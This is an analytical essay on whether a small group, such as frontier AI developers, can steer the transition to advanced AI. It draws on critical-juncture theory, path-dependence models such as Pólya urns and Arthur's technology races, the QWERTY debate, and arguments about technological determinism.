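# Can a small group steer the transition to advanced artificial intelligence?

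## What the question asks and how leverage can be measured

Several companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work that people can do. If they succeed, machines could take over much of the thinking that now goes into running economies, armies and governments. Historians and political scientists have long argued about how much individuals could change in earlier upheavals of this kind, and how much would have happened whoever was in charge.

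Perhaps a few hundred executives, board members and senior researchers make the main decisions at the frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. They choose what to train, what to release and how a model should behave, which looks like an unusual degree of control over the future. People can agree that this group makes the decisions and still disagree about what would have happened if it had chosen differently. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and their competitors are pursuing much the same goal with similar methods, so if one of them declines to do something, a rival might soon do it instead. In that case, the refusal would change little except which company made the product.

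A transitional period is the limited time in which one dominant form of intelligence or social order gives way to another and several outcomes are still possible. A limited group is a set of people small enough to act on a shared plan, such as a company's leadership, a research team or a few officials in one ministry. A small intervention, such as a clause in a treaty or a rule for training a model, takes few resources compared with those already in use. Leverage is how much a given effort changes the probability of an outcome, and how long the change lasts.

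Structural forces work against leverage. These are pressures, such as competition, cost, geography and physical limits, that push towards the same outcome whoever makes the decisions. Where they are strong, we should expect convergence, meaning that separate histories arrive at similar outcomes from different starting points. Outcomes are more contingent where these forces are weak, meaning that a different event or choice could easily have changed them. Contingency alone doesn't give anyone control, because steering means changing an outcome in a direction chosen in advance, and a group can disturb the course of events without doing that.

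### What there is to steer

"The outcome" of a transition covers several things, and a group might have leverage over one of them and none over the rest.

Whether a technology arrives at all is probably the hardest thing to change, because preventing it requires every capable builder to abstain. The date of arrival is a little easier to change. If a company with a year's lead stops work, it can delay the technology by up to a year before the next company catches up. The order and form of arrival can also vary. Reliable ways of checking an AI system's behaviour might come before or after systems that could do serious harm, and a developer might let anyone download a model or keep it on its own servers. A lead of a few months could decide who controls the technology, even if it hardly changes the date of arrival. Developers also shape the technology's values, meaning the goals and habits they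 train into it. Two companies could release equally capable models in the same week but have trained quite different values into them.

The political scientists Capoccia and Kelemen point out in *The Study of Critical Junctures* (2007) that when one institution is very open to change, another may not be. A country's party system can be open to change while its form of government stays fixed. Anyone who claims that the present is a decisive moment for AI therefore has to say what it is decisive for.

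### When an effect lasts

Suppose a group does change one of these things. The change may still wash out, which is to say that its effect fades until the outcome is what it would have been anyway. Over very long periods many people expect this of nearly everything we do. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay in a series on improving the long-run future, the philosopher William MacAskill replies by setting out what an effect would need in order to escape the objection:

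- It must be path-dependent. Path dependence is the dependence of a later outcome on the order of earlier events as well as on present conditions; MacAskill's test is that the effect could easily have failed to occur if history had gone another way.
- It must be extremely persistent, lasting in expectation for a meaningful fraction of the lifetime of civilisation.
- It must be predictable in value, so that knowing about it changes how good we expect the future to be, even the very distant future.

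Persistence is a strict test here. A law that shaped a country for fifty years and then lapsed would fail it, even though the law mattered to the people who lived under it. Predictability is easier to meet than it sounds because it concerns expected value, so a group can meet it while being wrong about most of the details.

People who worry about washing out often make an exception for human extinction because it is permanent. MacAskill thinks this exception is weaker than it looks. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he puts the chance that another species would eventually rebuild civilisation at more than 50%. Even if all life on Earth ended, he gives about a 50% chance that aliens would settle our part of the cosmos. Preventing extinction would then mostly affect who occupies the region, and in his illustration its expected value might be 75% lower than it first seemed.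 These figures are guesses, but the reasoning is the same as for rival companies: an act is worth less when someone else would have filled the gap, unless the replacement would have been worse.

The strongest kind of lasting effect is called lock-in, and Forethought takes its definition from Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. A feature of the world is locked in at a given time if its long-run outcome is notably uncertain before then and far fewer outcomes have any serious probability afterwards. Suppose the United States or China becomes the dominant power after the creation of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. This could count as lock-in even if the winner's system of government kept changing for centuries, because it would rule out a large share of the futures that had been possible.

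MacAskill nevertheless finds the term "lock-in" awkward because it suggests that change is impossible, whereas some of the cases that worry him most involve rulers who could change course at any time but never will. There is also no sharp line between lock-in and ordinary path dependence, since "notable" uncertainty is a matter of degree. The definition leaves open whether AI could hold values or power in place for so long.

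### Critical junctures and how to score them

MacAskill's conditions distinguish lasting effects from temporary ones, but they don't identify when a group can have a lasting effect. The most developed tool for that is the idea of a critical juncture. Capoccia and Kelemen define one as a fairly brief period during which actors' choices are much more likely to affect a given outcome than before or after it. Structural constraints loosen during this period, powerful people have more options than usual, and their choices start a path-dependent process that narrows the options again.

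"Short" is relative to what follows, so a decade might count as a juncture for an outcome a century later but not for an outcome one year later. The definition also excludes tipping points, where pressure that has built up for years crosses a threshold, because they involve no short period in which choices mattered more. The definition does not require change, so a period in which several options were open and the old order narrowly survived also counts as a juncture.

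How critical was it? Capoccia and Kelemen propose two measures. The probability jump combines the rise in the probability of the outcome, counted from its lowest point just before or during the juncture, with how close to 1 the probability stands afterwards. Temporal leverage is the duration of the juncture's impact relative to the duration of the juncture itself. If p₀ is the lowest probability, p₁ the probability afterwards, d the length of the juncture and L the length of its legacy, one version is:

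probability jump = (p₁ − p₀) / (1 − ln p₁)

temporal leverage = ln(L / d)

In an invented case, governments and companies settle over two years who may operate the most capable AI systems, and the settlement lasts for fifty years. The probability of this settlement is 0.1 at its lowest and 0.6 by the end of the two years. The probability jump is 0.5 divided by 1.51, or about 0.33. The legacy is 25 times as long as the juncture, and the natural logarithm of 25 is about 3.2. Multiplying the probability jump by this logarithm gives a score of roughly 1.07.

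If the bargaining had taken ten years instead of two, the ratio would drop to 5 and the score would halve. If the two years of bargaining had only raised the probability from 0.9 to 0.95, the score would be about 0.15, which fits the common-sense view that people who join when a matter is nearly settled do less to settle it. The settlement would have to last 1,250 years to double the original score through persistence alone.

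The last result comes from the logarithm, which Capoccia and Kelemen included because events in the distant past would otherwise get the highest scores even if they had barely changed the probabilities. For somebody with MacAskill's concerns, the logarithm discounts time far too heavily. Capoccia and Kelemen also say that historians should not calculate scores. They offer the formula as a way to make explicit what people already argue about when they argue over turning points. It is best used that way, because nobody has good estimates of the probabilities.

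The score also describes a whole period rather than a single group. In the invented case, the probability rose by 0.5, but hundreds of people took part, and one campaign might account for 0.02 of the rise. To measure a group's leverage, we have to compare the world in which it acted with one in which it didn't.

Capoccia and Kelemen class the writing of Article 177 of the Treaty of Rome, the founding treaty of what became the European Union, as a critical juncture. The article let national courts ask the European Court of Justice how to interpret European law. A low-level German customs official had suggested it, and it might easily have been left out. It brought the Court a steady flow of cases, gave national judges an ally in their domestic battles, and over the following decades helped to turn a treaty organisation into something close to a federation. Capoccia and Kelemen rate the Court's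 rulings of 1963 and 1964, which established that European law overrides national law and that individuals can rely on it directly, as much less critical. The Court had a standing interest in ruling that way and plenty of opportunities, so it might well have done so later if it had not done so then.

A necessary step can therefore have low leverage if someone would have taken it anyway. Article 177 is also a warning to anyone who hopes to steer, because the governments that agreed to this small intervention did not foresee its large and lasting effect.

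### What loosens and what selects

Soifer (2009), in *What is a Critical Juncture?*, separates two kinds of condition that accounts of critical junctures, or moments of openness, tend to conflate. Permissive conditions mark the loosening of constraints but don't determine the result. Productive conditions operate while the constraints are loose and produce the particular outcome, which lasts only if something reinforces it after the juncture closes.

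Germany in January 1933 shows the difference. Social and political crisis had loosened the constraints. The historian Henry Turner, whose book Capoccia and Kelemen use as their model case, argues that about a dozen men had the power to decide the outcome in the month before Hitler became chancellor. Their decisions took a month and the regime that followed lasted twelve years, so temporal leverage was very high. Their options were still limited. Turner thinks that a return to full democracy was already out of reach and that the realistic alternative was a military regime. His case rests partly on documents about how freely these men acted and partly on his judgement that a military regime could have lasted. He supports that judgement by citing the army's power to keep order and the Nazi party's falling vote. The judgement is plausible, but nobody can check it directly.

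Other scholars think the choices made during a juncture matter much less. Capoccia, in *Critical Junctures*, describes explanations in which a common shock hits several countries and small existing differences cause them to diverge. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson explain the divergence of rich and poor nations this way. If they are right, the people making decisions during a crisis matter less than the institutions they inherited. Capoccia replies that favourable conditions can exist for a long time without leading to change. People in Britain had demanded parliamentary reform since the mid-eighteenth century, but on Thomas Ertman's account the Reform Act of 1832 still needed particular decisions by a few politicians. Soifer says he is agnostic on the question.

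Collier and Munck (2022), in *Tradition and Innovation in Critical Juncture Research*, argue against including contingent choice in the definition of "critical juncture" and would rather assess the degree of contingency case by case. This matters for AI because, on Capoccia and Kelemen's definition, calling the present a critical juncture already asserts that choices now count for more than usual. That claim is in dispute, so it has to be supported with evidence before the label is applied. The label may not apply at all, since critics of the whole approach stress that many small adjustments can add up to a transformation.

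### Why no single method settles the question

The difficulty under all of this is that real history runs only once. When we say that a decision mattered, we are comparing what happened with something that did not. García-Montoya and Mahoney, in *The Logic of Critical Event Analysis* (2019), make the comparison explicit by asking in what share of possible versions of a case the event would have failed to occur, and how nearly the event was necessary or sufficient for the outcome. This disciplines the argument, but the possible versions are still imagined. Each kind of evidence makes up for part of what is missing:

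- Formal models show when a small early push could grow and when it would die away, given assumptions that may not hold in the world.
- Comparisons between societies turn one country's might-have-been into another country's record. The trouble is that a hidden common cause can mislead: a cautious company might both sign a safety pledge and build safer products, and the pledge would get credit that belongs to the caution.
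- Experiments with bacteria or groups of volunteers really do rerun history, in miniature.
- Experiments on AI systems can vary one training choice and hold the rest fixed, though they leave out the market and the state.
- Natural experiments use accidents, such as an assassin's aim, that come close to random assignment.
- Case histories draw on letters and minutes to establish which options people actually considered.
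- The record of AI development concerns the transition itself, but it is short and we do not know how it ends.
- Arguments about what advanced AI would make possible reach furthest ahead, and have the least past experience to check them against.

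## Models in which small early events decide the outcome

In a mathematical model, we can run the same process with and without a small intervention and compare the results. The models below are far simpler than any society, but in each one we can determine how large an intervention has to be, and when it has to come, to change the outcome.

### The Pólya urn

The Pólya urn, named after the mathematician George Pólya, starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back along with another of the same colour, and repeats this indefinitely. Each red draw makes red more likely next time, so early luck affects all later draws. After thousands of draws the share of red hardly changes. From this starting point, it is equally likely to settle at any value between 0 and 1.

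Suppose the urn holds r red balls out of n. After the next draw, the share of red is (r + 1)/(n + 1) with probability r/n, and r/(n + 1) otherwise. The probability-weighted average of the two is r/n, the current share. The expected final share therefore always equals the current share, which makes it easy to calculate an intervention's expected effect on the final share.

If we add a red ball at the start, two of the three balls are red and the expected final share of red rises from 1/2 to 2/3. If we wait until the urn holds fifty balls of each colour, adding one red ball makes 51 of the 101 balls red and raises the expected share by only about 0.005. We would need to add fifty red balls at that point to match the original effect. Adding one red ball to an evenly split urn of n balls raises the expected share by 1/(2(n + 1)), so the effect roughly halves each time the number of balls doubles.

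The effect is permanent, even when it is tiny, but it gives only loose control. With the extra red ball there from the start, blue still ends up with the majority a quarter of the time.

This urn also does not produce a monopoly, because the chance of drawing a colour only equals its share. A monopoly needs stronger feedback. If the chance were proportional to the square of the number of balls, for instance, two red balls against one blue would give red a 4/5 chance of the next draw instead of 2/3. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), the economic historian Paul David distinguishes the simple urn from a generalised version with unbounded increasing returns, in which the share of one colour eventually approaches 100%.

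### Competing technologies

In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), the economist W. Brian Arthur modelled a market in which a technology improves as more people adopt it. He had set out the mechanics in a working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983). Two technologies, A and B, compete to replace an obsolete one. Half of the adopters naturally prefer A and half prefer B. They arrive in random order, and each picks whichever technology offers them more at that moment and keeps it.

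In *Path Dependence*, the economic historian Douglas Puffert gives a numerical example with two technologies, A and B. When nobody has adopted either, a person who prefers A gets a payoff of 10 from A and 8 from B, and a person who prefers B gets the reverse. Every ten earlier adoptions of a technology add 1 to its payoff for everyone.

At first people choose their favourites, so each arrival raises or lowers A's lead by one, as if by a coin toss. If A gets more than twenty adopters ahead, its extra users are worth more than 2 to a newcomer, and even people who prefer B choose A, so every later arrival adds to A's lead. The same happens for B if it gets more than twenty ahead. Mathematicians call these limits absorbing barriers, because a random walk that reaches one never leaves it. One technology is certain to take the whole market eventually, but nobody can predict which one from the preferences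 and payoffs alone.

If each adoption were worth twice as much, the barriers would stand at a lead of ten instead of twenty. A's chance of winning is its distance from the losing barrier divided by the distance between the two:

chance that A wins = (A's lead + 10) / 20

A's chance of reaching its barrier first is 50% at the start. Two extra adopters for A raise it to 12/20, or 60%. After either barrier has been reached, two extra adopters do not change the outcome.

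A push in the urn has gradually less effect the later it comes. In Arthur's model, two extra adopters add ten percentage points whether they come after ten arrivals or after ninety, provided the race is still open. But the chance that it is still open falls with each stretch of arrivals. Races take 100 arrivals on average to reach a barrier, and about 37% are still undecided at that point. After 300 arrivals, only about 3% are. A group that had to commit in advance to acting after the hundredth arrival could therefore expect to gain less than four points.

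Strong feedback gives a small group more leverage but less time to use it. When feedback is weaker, with the barriers at twenty, the same push adds only five points, but the race lasts four times as long on average.

Structural forces still set the odds. If the people who prefer A were twice as attached to it, B would need a lead of twenty to win them over, while A would still need a lead of only ten to win over those who prefer B. A would then win two-thirds of the time without any push. Arthur uses "small events" to mean whatever the observer doesn't know, which in this model is only the order in which people arrive.

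The winner can also be the worse technology. In another of Arthur's examples, everyone has the same preferences. Technology A is worth 10 to its first adopter, and its value rises by 1 with every ten adoptions. B starts at 4 and rises by 3 with every ten. Each newcomer sensibly picks A, although after ninety people have done so A is worth 19, and B would have been worth 31 had they chosen it instead. A sponsor could reverse this at the start by paying just over twenty people to adopt B, but would have to pay just over fifty once ninety people had chosen A.

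According to Arthur, a government that favours one technology does best to tilt the process towards it at the outset. If the government waits and then tries to keep a losing technology alive, a small subsidy achieves nothing and a large one may drive out the current winner. Arthur also admits that governments may find it hard to tell which technology will be better in the long run.

### Return to trend

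More users can also make a technology less attractive. For example, hydroelectric power gets more expensive as it spreads because builders use the best dam sites first. In Arthur's model with diminishing returns, newcomers choose a technology once it falls far enough behind. This brings the market back to an even split, so the order in which early users arrive doesn't affect the outcome.

The simplest model of this kind has a trend and a deviation from it:

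next deviation = 0.9 × current deviation

If a deviation shrinks by 10% at each step, about 0.5% of it is left after fifty steps. Half of it is gone in fewer than seven steps, so doubling the push makes its effect last fewer than seven steps longer. To hold the system away from its trend, a group would have to replace a tenth of the deviation at every step.

When the effects of events fade over time, the advice to act early is reversed. Someone who wants to change the situation at step fifty should act at step forty-nine, because the effects of anything done at step one will have faded by then. The effects of wartime bombing seem to have faded in this way in cities that regained their former size.

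The result depends heavily on the survival rate. If 99% of a deviation survives each step, about 61% is left after fifty steps but less than 1% after five hundred. If each step is a year, a historian with fifty years of records could easily mistake this slow decay for a permanent change.

### Two basins and a ridge

A system can return to trend after most disturbances and still have more than one possible future. Imagine a ball in a landscape with two valleys and a ridge between them. The area from which the ball rolls into a given valley is that valley's basin. A standard equation for this is:

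dx/dt = x − x³

Here x is the position of the system, and dx/dt is how fast it moves. The valley floors are at −1 and 1, and the ridge is at 0. A push of 0.1 at position −0.8 has no lasting effect, because the system rolls back to −1. At position −0.05, the same push carries the system over the ridge, and it ends at 1.

Near the ridge, waiting increases the push needed to change the outcome, because the system speeds up as it moves away. From 0.05, a push of just over 0.05 sends it into the other valley. Two units of time later, the system has reached about 0.35, and the push must be about seven times as large.

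We can represent outside pressure by adding a positive constant to the right-hand side of the equation. This makes the valley at −1 shallower, and once the constant exceeds about 0.38 the valley disappears. The system then ends up on the positive side wherever it started, and pushing it towards −1 no longer changes that. It stays on the positive side even after the outside pressure stops.

In these terms, a critical juncture is a period in which a society is close to a ridge. This helps a group that wants to steer the outcome only if the group knows which way to push and its push is at least as large as the accidental pushes happening at the same time.

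### The QWERTY dispute

David's example of a real process with strong feedback was the typewriter keyboard. Christopher Latham Sholes, a printer in Milwaukee, applied for a typewriter patent in 1867. The typebars, the metal arms that carry the letters, tended to jam when they rose in quick succession, and Sholes spent years rearranging the keys to prevent this. The arms maker Remington took on the machine in 1873. At the start of the 1880s, the United States probably had no more than about 5,000 QWERTY machines. Competitors soon offered designs without typebars, which didn't jam this way, and some of these put ten letters that can spell over 70% of English words in the main row.

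David thinks that touch typing, which appeared in the late 1880s, made QWERTY the standard. The people who developed the method used Remington's QWERTY keyboard. Employers then had a reason to buy the machines that trained typists knew, and new typists had a reason to learn the keyboard that employers owned. Manufacturers could change their keys cheaply, but typists could not easily retrain, so manufacturers switched to the layout typists knew. By the mid-1890s the industry was settling on QWERTY, even though better engineering was removing the original reason for it.

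David concluded that the industry had standardised too early on "the wrong system". As evidence he cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s with a rival keyboard that August Dvorak had patented in 1936. The experiments suggested that retraining typists on it would pay for itself within ten days of full-time work.

*The Fable of the Keys*, by the economists Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), attacked this account. Puffert reports that it showed the experiments to be dubious and cited ergonomic studies that put Dvorak's advantage at 2% to 6%. It also argued that retraining could never be profitable, which seems to be right. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Galbraith and Kay, 2025) adds that Dvorak himself, then a naval officer, conducted and wrote up the Navy's 1944 study. A US government study of 20 typists, published in 1956, found no case for switching.

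Liebowitz and Margolis also objected to the models because Arthur's adopters don't look ahead and nobody owns either technology. In a real market, the owner of B could sell early copies below cost and recover the loss later. Typewriter makers could likewise have taught people to type on whatever keyboard they sold. Puffert replies that Liebowitz and Margolis gave no evidence that makers did this in the years when QWERTY won, while David showed that independent teachers were teaching QWERTY. Subsidising B also makes sense only if its owner knows it will turn out better, and people often don't know this about a new technology.

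Galbraith and Kay go further and deny that QWERTY is a case of path dependence at all. They argue that Sholes deliberately put letters that rarely occur together on neighbouring typebars. Kay had earlier checked this against a 145,000-word book by Mark Twain and found 146 places where adjacent letters in a word would have used neighbouring typebars on a QWERTY machine, against 2,358 with Dvorak's layout. This is good evidence that the design was deliberate. Galbraith and Kay also point out that anyone can now rearrange a computer keyboard in software, yet almost everyone keeps QWERTY.

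Neither point rules out path dependence. Modern keyboards have no typebars, so the layout's suitability for typebars can't explain why people use it today. Software can easily change the keys, but the typist still has to relearn them. Galbraith and Kay also argue that QWERTY remains efficient because it makes typists alternate hands. This would explain its use without relying on history, but their test covered only the ten most common letter pairs and the five most common triples.

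The claim that survives the dispute is weaker than the one that made QWERTY famous. Early history probably helped decide which of several workable layouts won, but the market probably did not lock in a keyboard much worse than the alternatives. Puffert cites the ergonomics expert Donald Norman's estimate that QWERTY is about 10% less efficient than its rivals, which is towards the high end of the estimates. How much early history mattered depends on who taught people to type in the 1880s and 1890s, which nobody seems to have established.

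Puffert's stronger example is the width of railway track. The engineer George Stephenson used a gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches on the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, which opened in 1830, because he had worked with it on a mining tramway. His rivals for the contract had proposed 5 feet 6 inches. New lines matched the gauge of the lines they joined, and Stephenson's is now used on over half of the world's railways, although many engineers would prefer something wider. His choice has had an effect for nearly two centuries, but he wasn't trying to set a world standard.

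Companies have also steered such a race on purpose. In the 1970s, JVC shared its VHS video system with several large manufacturers and chose a longer playing time, while Sony launched the rival Betamax without major partners. Distributors came to expect VHS to win and backed it, which helped it win. Liebowitz and Margolis think VHS succeeded because customers wanted the longer tape. Both explanations could be true, since the longer playing time could have given VHS an early lead that distributors' support then enlarged.

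### An attempt to model intelligence itself

Williams (2025), in *Intelligence Sequencing and the Path-Dependence of Intelligence Evolution*, applies models of this sort to the transition to advanced AI. The paper contrasts AGI with decentralised collective intelligence, which is problem-solving spread over a network with no central control. Williams claims that whichever becomes dominant first determines the long-run outcome. Intelligence would stay centralised and competitive if AGI came first, and cooperative if collective intelligence did. Williams also claims that past a threshold, neither path can turn into the other, and concludes that delaying AGI is more important than aligning its goals with human values.

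That conclusion needs the outcomes to be irreversible, and Williams offers three pieces of mathematics in support. One is a general equation for the state of intelligence, S, under outside constraints, λ:

dS/dt = f(S, λ)

Williams says that f has thresholds beyond which the system locks in, but never specifies f. The thresholds are an assumption, because the same equation would describe a return to trend if f were −0.1 × S. Williams also writes that a large enough outside force could reverse the outcome, which would make it hard to undo but not irreversible.

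Another equation comes from evolutionary game theory. It describes how the fraction x of cooperative systems changes when cooperation has payoff P_C and competition has payoff P_D:

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(P_C − P_D)

In Williams's equation, the payoffs don't depend on x. If cooperation has the higher payoff, x rises towards 1 whether it starts at 1% or 99%, and if competition does, x falls towards 0. The order in which systems arrive therefore doesn't affect the outcome. For it to matter, the payoff to cooperation would have to grow as more systems cooperated. If P_C − P_D were equal to x − 0.4, for example, x would rise towards 1 from any starting point above 40% and fall towards 0 from any below it. Williams describes this kind of feedback in words but leaves it out of the equation.

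In the remaining model, a newcomer to a network joins the AGI side with a probability equal to that side's share of existing connections. If each newcomer brings one connection, this is the simple Pólya urn. A side with 90% of the connections can expect to keep about 90%, and there is no threshold or drift towards monopoly. Williams's monopoly would need the stronger feedback of the generalised urn.

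Williams thus assumes irreversibility rather than deriving it. There are plausible reasons in the paper to expect some feedback, such as early monopolies controlling the computing infrastructure that later systems need, but they don't establish how strong the feedback is. Williams also compares the process to changes of state in physics, including the formation of a Bose–Einstein condensate, a state of matter that appears near absolute zero. That change, however, is reversed when the condensate is warmed. Williams proposes simulations, historical case studies and an analysis of real research networks as tests, but does not carry them out.

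### What we would have to measure

Which model fits a real case depends on how newcomers respond to a lead. If they join the leader in proportion to its share, the simple urn is a reasonable model, but if they join at a higher rate than that, we should expect a monopoly. A small lead isn't enough to show which model applies. Arthur notes that two technologies can share a market if the benefits of extra users eventually run out, even if those benefits were strong at first. For AI developers, we would need to know whether a company that is ahead with one generation of models tends to be further ahead with the next.

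We also need to know how much of a disturbance survives each year, and the records must be long enough to distinguish slow fading from permanence, because many things that look permanent are only slow to change. Galbraith and Kay similarly argue, using criteria from the political scientists Jackson and Kollman, that a claim of path dependence needs a theoretical reason for the early state to last, evidence that it still matters after a very long time, and an equilibrium that the process itself sustains.

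If there are two basins, the distance to the boundary between them matters most. In Arthur's model, this is the difference between the current lead and the lead at which adopters abandon their first preference, so researchers could in principle estimate it by asking adopters what would make them switch. It also depends on whether anyone owns the technology that is behind and can afford to subsidise it. Evidence that an event was unlikely doesn't help estimate this distance. García-Montoya and Mahoney treat contingency and causal importance as separate quantities, and an unlikely event far from the boundary is highly contingent but has almost no causal importance.

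These measurements may come too late to be useful. As Puffert recounts, David argued in 1987 that lock-in can happen before anyone knows what benefits the different paths will bring. There may be only a handful of adopters to study in the years when a small push would have the most effect.

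## The argument that competition decides the outcome

In Arthur's market, either technology can win because each new user makes a technology more attractive to the next. But suppose one technology is more useful than the other, however many people already use it. Groups that adopt it then gain on groups that don't, and early accidents affect only how long this takes. If advanced AI is like that, the people who run frontier developers may decide much less than they appear to, because a group that holds back will lose ground to one that doesn't.

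This argument is a form of technological determinism, the view that technology develops largely by a logic of its own and shapes society more than society shapes it. Few academics admit to holding this view. Allan Dafoe, who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, tried to defend part of it in his doctoral work. In a 2025 interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, he recalled that the Cornell department where he began his doctorate regarded determinism as a straw man.

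### How competition takes away a choice

Critics of determinism say that a technology only opens a door and leaves people free to walk through it. Dafoe accepts this but adds that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through". When a new technology appears, most groups can ignore it for a while. Eventually one group uses it in a way that makes it richer or better armed. Its rivals then have to adopt the technology too or lose resources to that group, even if nobody wants the result. Dafoe calls this theory military-economic adaptationism.

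We can express the idea with an equation like the one Williams used, in which the payoffs stay fixed. If x is the adopters' share of everyone's resources, and s is how much faster their resources grow each year, then:

dx/dt = s × x(1 − x)

Suppose the adopters start with 1% of all resources. If they grow one percentage point a year faster than everyone else, they need about 460 years to reach half. If they grow ten points faster, they need about 46. A refusal can therefore last longer than the lifetimes of everyone who chose it and still fail. It could last indefinitely only if every group joined it, because the adopters' share would then stay at zero. A single defector would be enough to end it.

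Dafoe describes several layers of selection. What a person builds today depends mostly on their own ideas. To spread it across a society, they need money and the tolerance of other groups, so economic competition starts to matter. Over decades or centuries, a society also has to survive its neighbours' armies. Dafoe puts the natural environment above all of these, since a society can defeat its rivals and still exhaust the resources it lives on. In his scheme, people have less freedom to choose a way of living the more widely it has to spread and the longer it has to last.

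The threat of defeat can lead governments to reform without a war, because they can imagine losing and change in time to avoid it. Dafoe compares this to aircraft designers testing a wing in a wind tunnel instead of crashing planes. Milner and Solstad argue in *Technological Change and the International System* that competition among states makes leaders more willing to speed up the adoption of foreign technology, because they want to avoid attack or coercion. But the theory is harder to test if the threat can work without a war. A government that copies a powerful neighbour may fear it or may simply admire it, and Dafoe concedes that the two motives are hard to separate.

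Dafoe takes one example from Thomas Hughes, a historian of energy systems. Britain long relied on local power stations under local control, which suited its ideas about democracy. Dafoe says this lasted until the Second World War, when the extra cost became too great and the country moved towards a national grid. But Parliament had set up a board to build the grid in 1926, so cost was already overriding the political preference for local control in peacetime.

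### Why close-up studies find more choice

The scholars who rejected determinism mostly studied how particular technologies came about. They found that people with different aims argued over what a bicycle or an aeroplane should be, and that many designs failed. People who compare whole societies over centuries are more likely to find trends that nobody seems to control. Dafoe thinks that, throughout the literature, scholars who study technological change more closely find more choice.

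Dafoe puts this down partly to the methods. Wars are common over centuries, but a researcher who spends a year in a laboratory probably won't see one. He imagines a science of water in which some researchers study the effects of wind and others study the effects of thrown rocks. If somebody then noticed that the water level follows the Moon, the others would be wrong to dismiss this just because nobody can yet explain how the Moon pulls on water.

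The analogy makes Dafoe's case look stronger than it is, because we already know that the Moon causes tides, while a smooth trend in history could have many causes. Dafoe mentions Moore's law, the steady exponential growth in the number of transistors on a chip, but he agrees that such trends are not enough to prove his theory. Chip companies also planned around the expected rate of progress, so they partly organised the trend themselves.

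Another of his examples is the recovery of Germany and Japan, which returned to their pre-war paths of economic growth within about a decade of the Second World War. But West Germany and Japan came out of the war with new constitutions and new allies, and their governments behaved very differently from the ones that had started it. A comparison of economic output alone would miss these changes.

### The claim that the future is already written

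Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, take determinism much further than Dafoe does. They work at Mechanize, a company that aims to automate jobs, and their essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply. They have an obvious interest in persuading people that automation is coming anyway, so the evidence needs checking, but the argument could still be right. It goes as follows:

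1. Every technology depends on earlier ones. Nobody could have made a telescope before people knew how to grind lenses.
2. Once the earlier technologies exist, somebody soon takes the next step. If one inventor doesn't, another will.
3. Isolated societies arrive at the same technologies, so there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem.
4. People can delay or regulate a technology that gives quick and overwhelming advantages, but they can't keep the world from developing it.
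5. AI that replaces workers has such an advantage over AI that assists them. A person with a better vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room, whereas a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms by themselves.
6. Full automation is therefore inevitable. It is also desirable, so we should speed it up.

The last step of the argument is hard to reconcile with the title. Barnett and colleagues expect automation to bring medical cures that could greatly extend the lives of billions of people alive today. If so, a ten-year delay would lead to an enormous number of preventable deaths. If they are wrong and most people would lose their income with nothing to replace it, ten years of preparation could be just as valuable. They accept that people can hasten or delay automation, so even by their account, the remaining choices are very important. Their evidence is mainly about which technologies will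 eventually exist, and much less about who will control them or what values they will have.

### What simultaneous invention shows

The evidence that somebody always takes the next step comes largely from cases where several people independently invented the same thing. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France each discovered the modern process for smelting aluminium in 1886. Hans von Ohain ran a jet engine in Germany in March 1937, and Frank Whittle ran one in Britain a month later. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876.

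Historians and sociologists have collected many more examples of independent discovery. William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas searched for parallel inventions and discoveries made between 1420 and 1901. Kelly (2010) reports that they found five claimants to the steamboat and at least six people who claimed to have applied electricity to railways. They asked, "Given the railroad and electric motors, is not the electric railroad inevitable?" The sociologist Robert Merton called independent multiple discovery the normal pattern in science, and thought that discoveries made only once were the ones that needed explaining.

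These lists include only things people did invent, which is a serious weakness. An invention that was possible in 1850 but that nobody thought of left no patent filings. Suppose that the number of people who independently make each possible invention in some period follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare, independent events. If the average is 1.3, about 37% of possible inventions have two or more independent inventors, about 35% have one, and about 27% have none. Merton would then be right that multiple discovery is more common than single discovery, yet people would have missed more than a quarter of what they could have invented.

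But if the average is five, they miss less than 1%. Several AI companies with large research staffs now work on the same problems with similar methods, so an idea within reach of one is probably within reach of the others. Barnett and colleagues estimate that the computing power to train a model like GPT-4 became available in about 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. That two-year gap is short, but this is only one case, chosen in hindsight.

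Hall and Héroult could also draw on the same published chemistry, and both lived when electricity was becoming cheap. Their story is good evidence that aluminium smelting didn't depend on either of them, but it doesn't show whether a society with a different scientific tradition would have reached the same point by 1886, or by 1986. To find out, we need to compare societies that had no contact with each other.

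### The Old World and the Americas

The Americas are the closest thing we have to a second run of history. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish had been developing separately for more than 10,000 years. Barnett and colleagues point out that both nonetheless irrigated and terraced their fields, laid out cities in rectangular grids and built large stone monuments. Both also had kings, hereditary nobles, tax officials and professional armies. The Spanish had taken some of their ideas and practices from elsewhere (the number zero came to Europe from India), so it makes more sense to compare the Old World with the New than to count each country separately. The convergence is still impressive, but this comparison includes only two regions.

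The wheel is a harder case. People in ancient Mexico put wheels on toys but never used them for transport. The usual explanation is that they had no animals to pull carts. That would make the wheel less useful in Mexico than in Spain, which a determinist can easily accept. In *Technocalvinism*, a point-by-point reply to the Mechanize essay, Drago answers that people could have pushed wheelbarrows, and that the Incas had llamas but used them only to carry packs. If he is right, a useful technology can go unused for centuries among people who understand the principle. Either way, we know of nobody who decided against carts, so the example is poor evidence for steering.

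Two societies can develop along similar lines in the long run and still differ enough at a given moment for one to conquer the other. The Spanish arrived in Mexico with steel, guns and ocean-going ships, and the Aztecs had none of these. If the Americas had stayed isolated for another few thousand years, their people might well have invented all three. But the gap at the time, together with smallpox and the help of local allies, determined who would rule Mexico.

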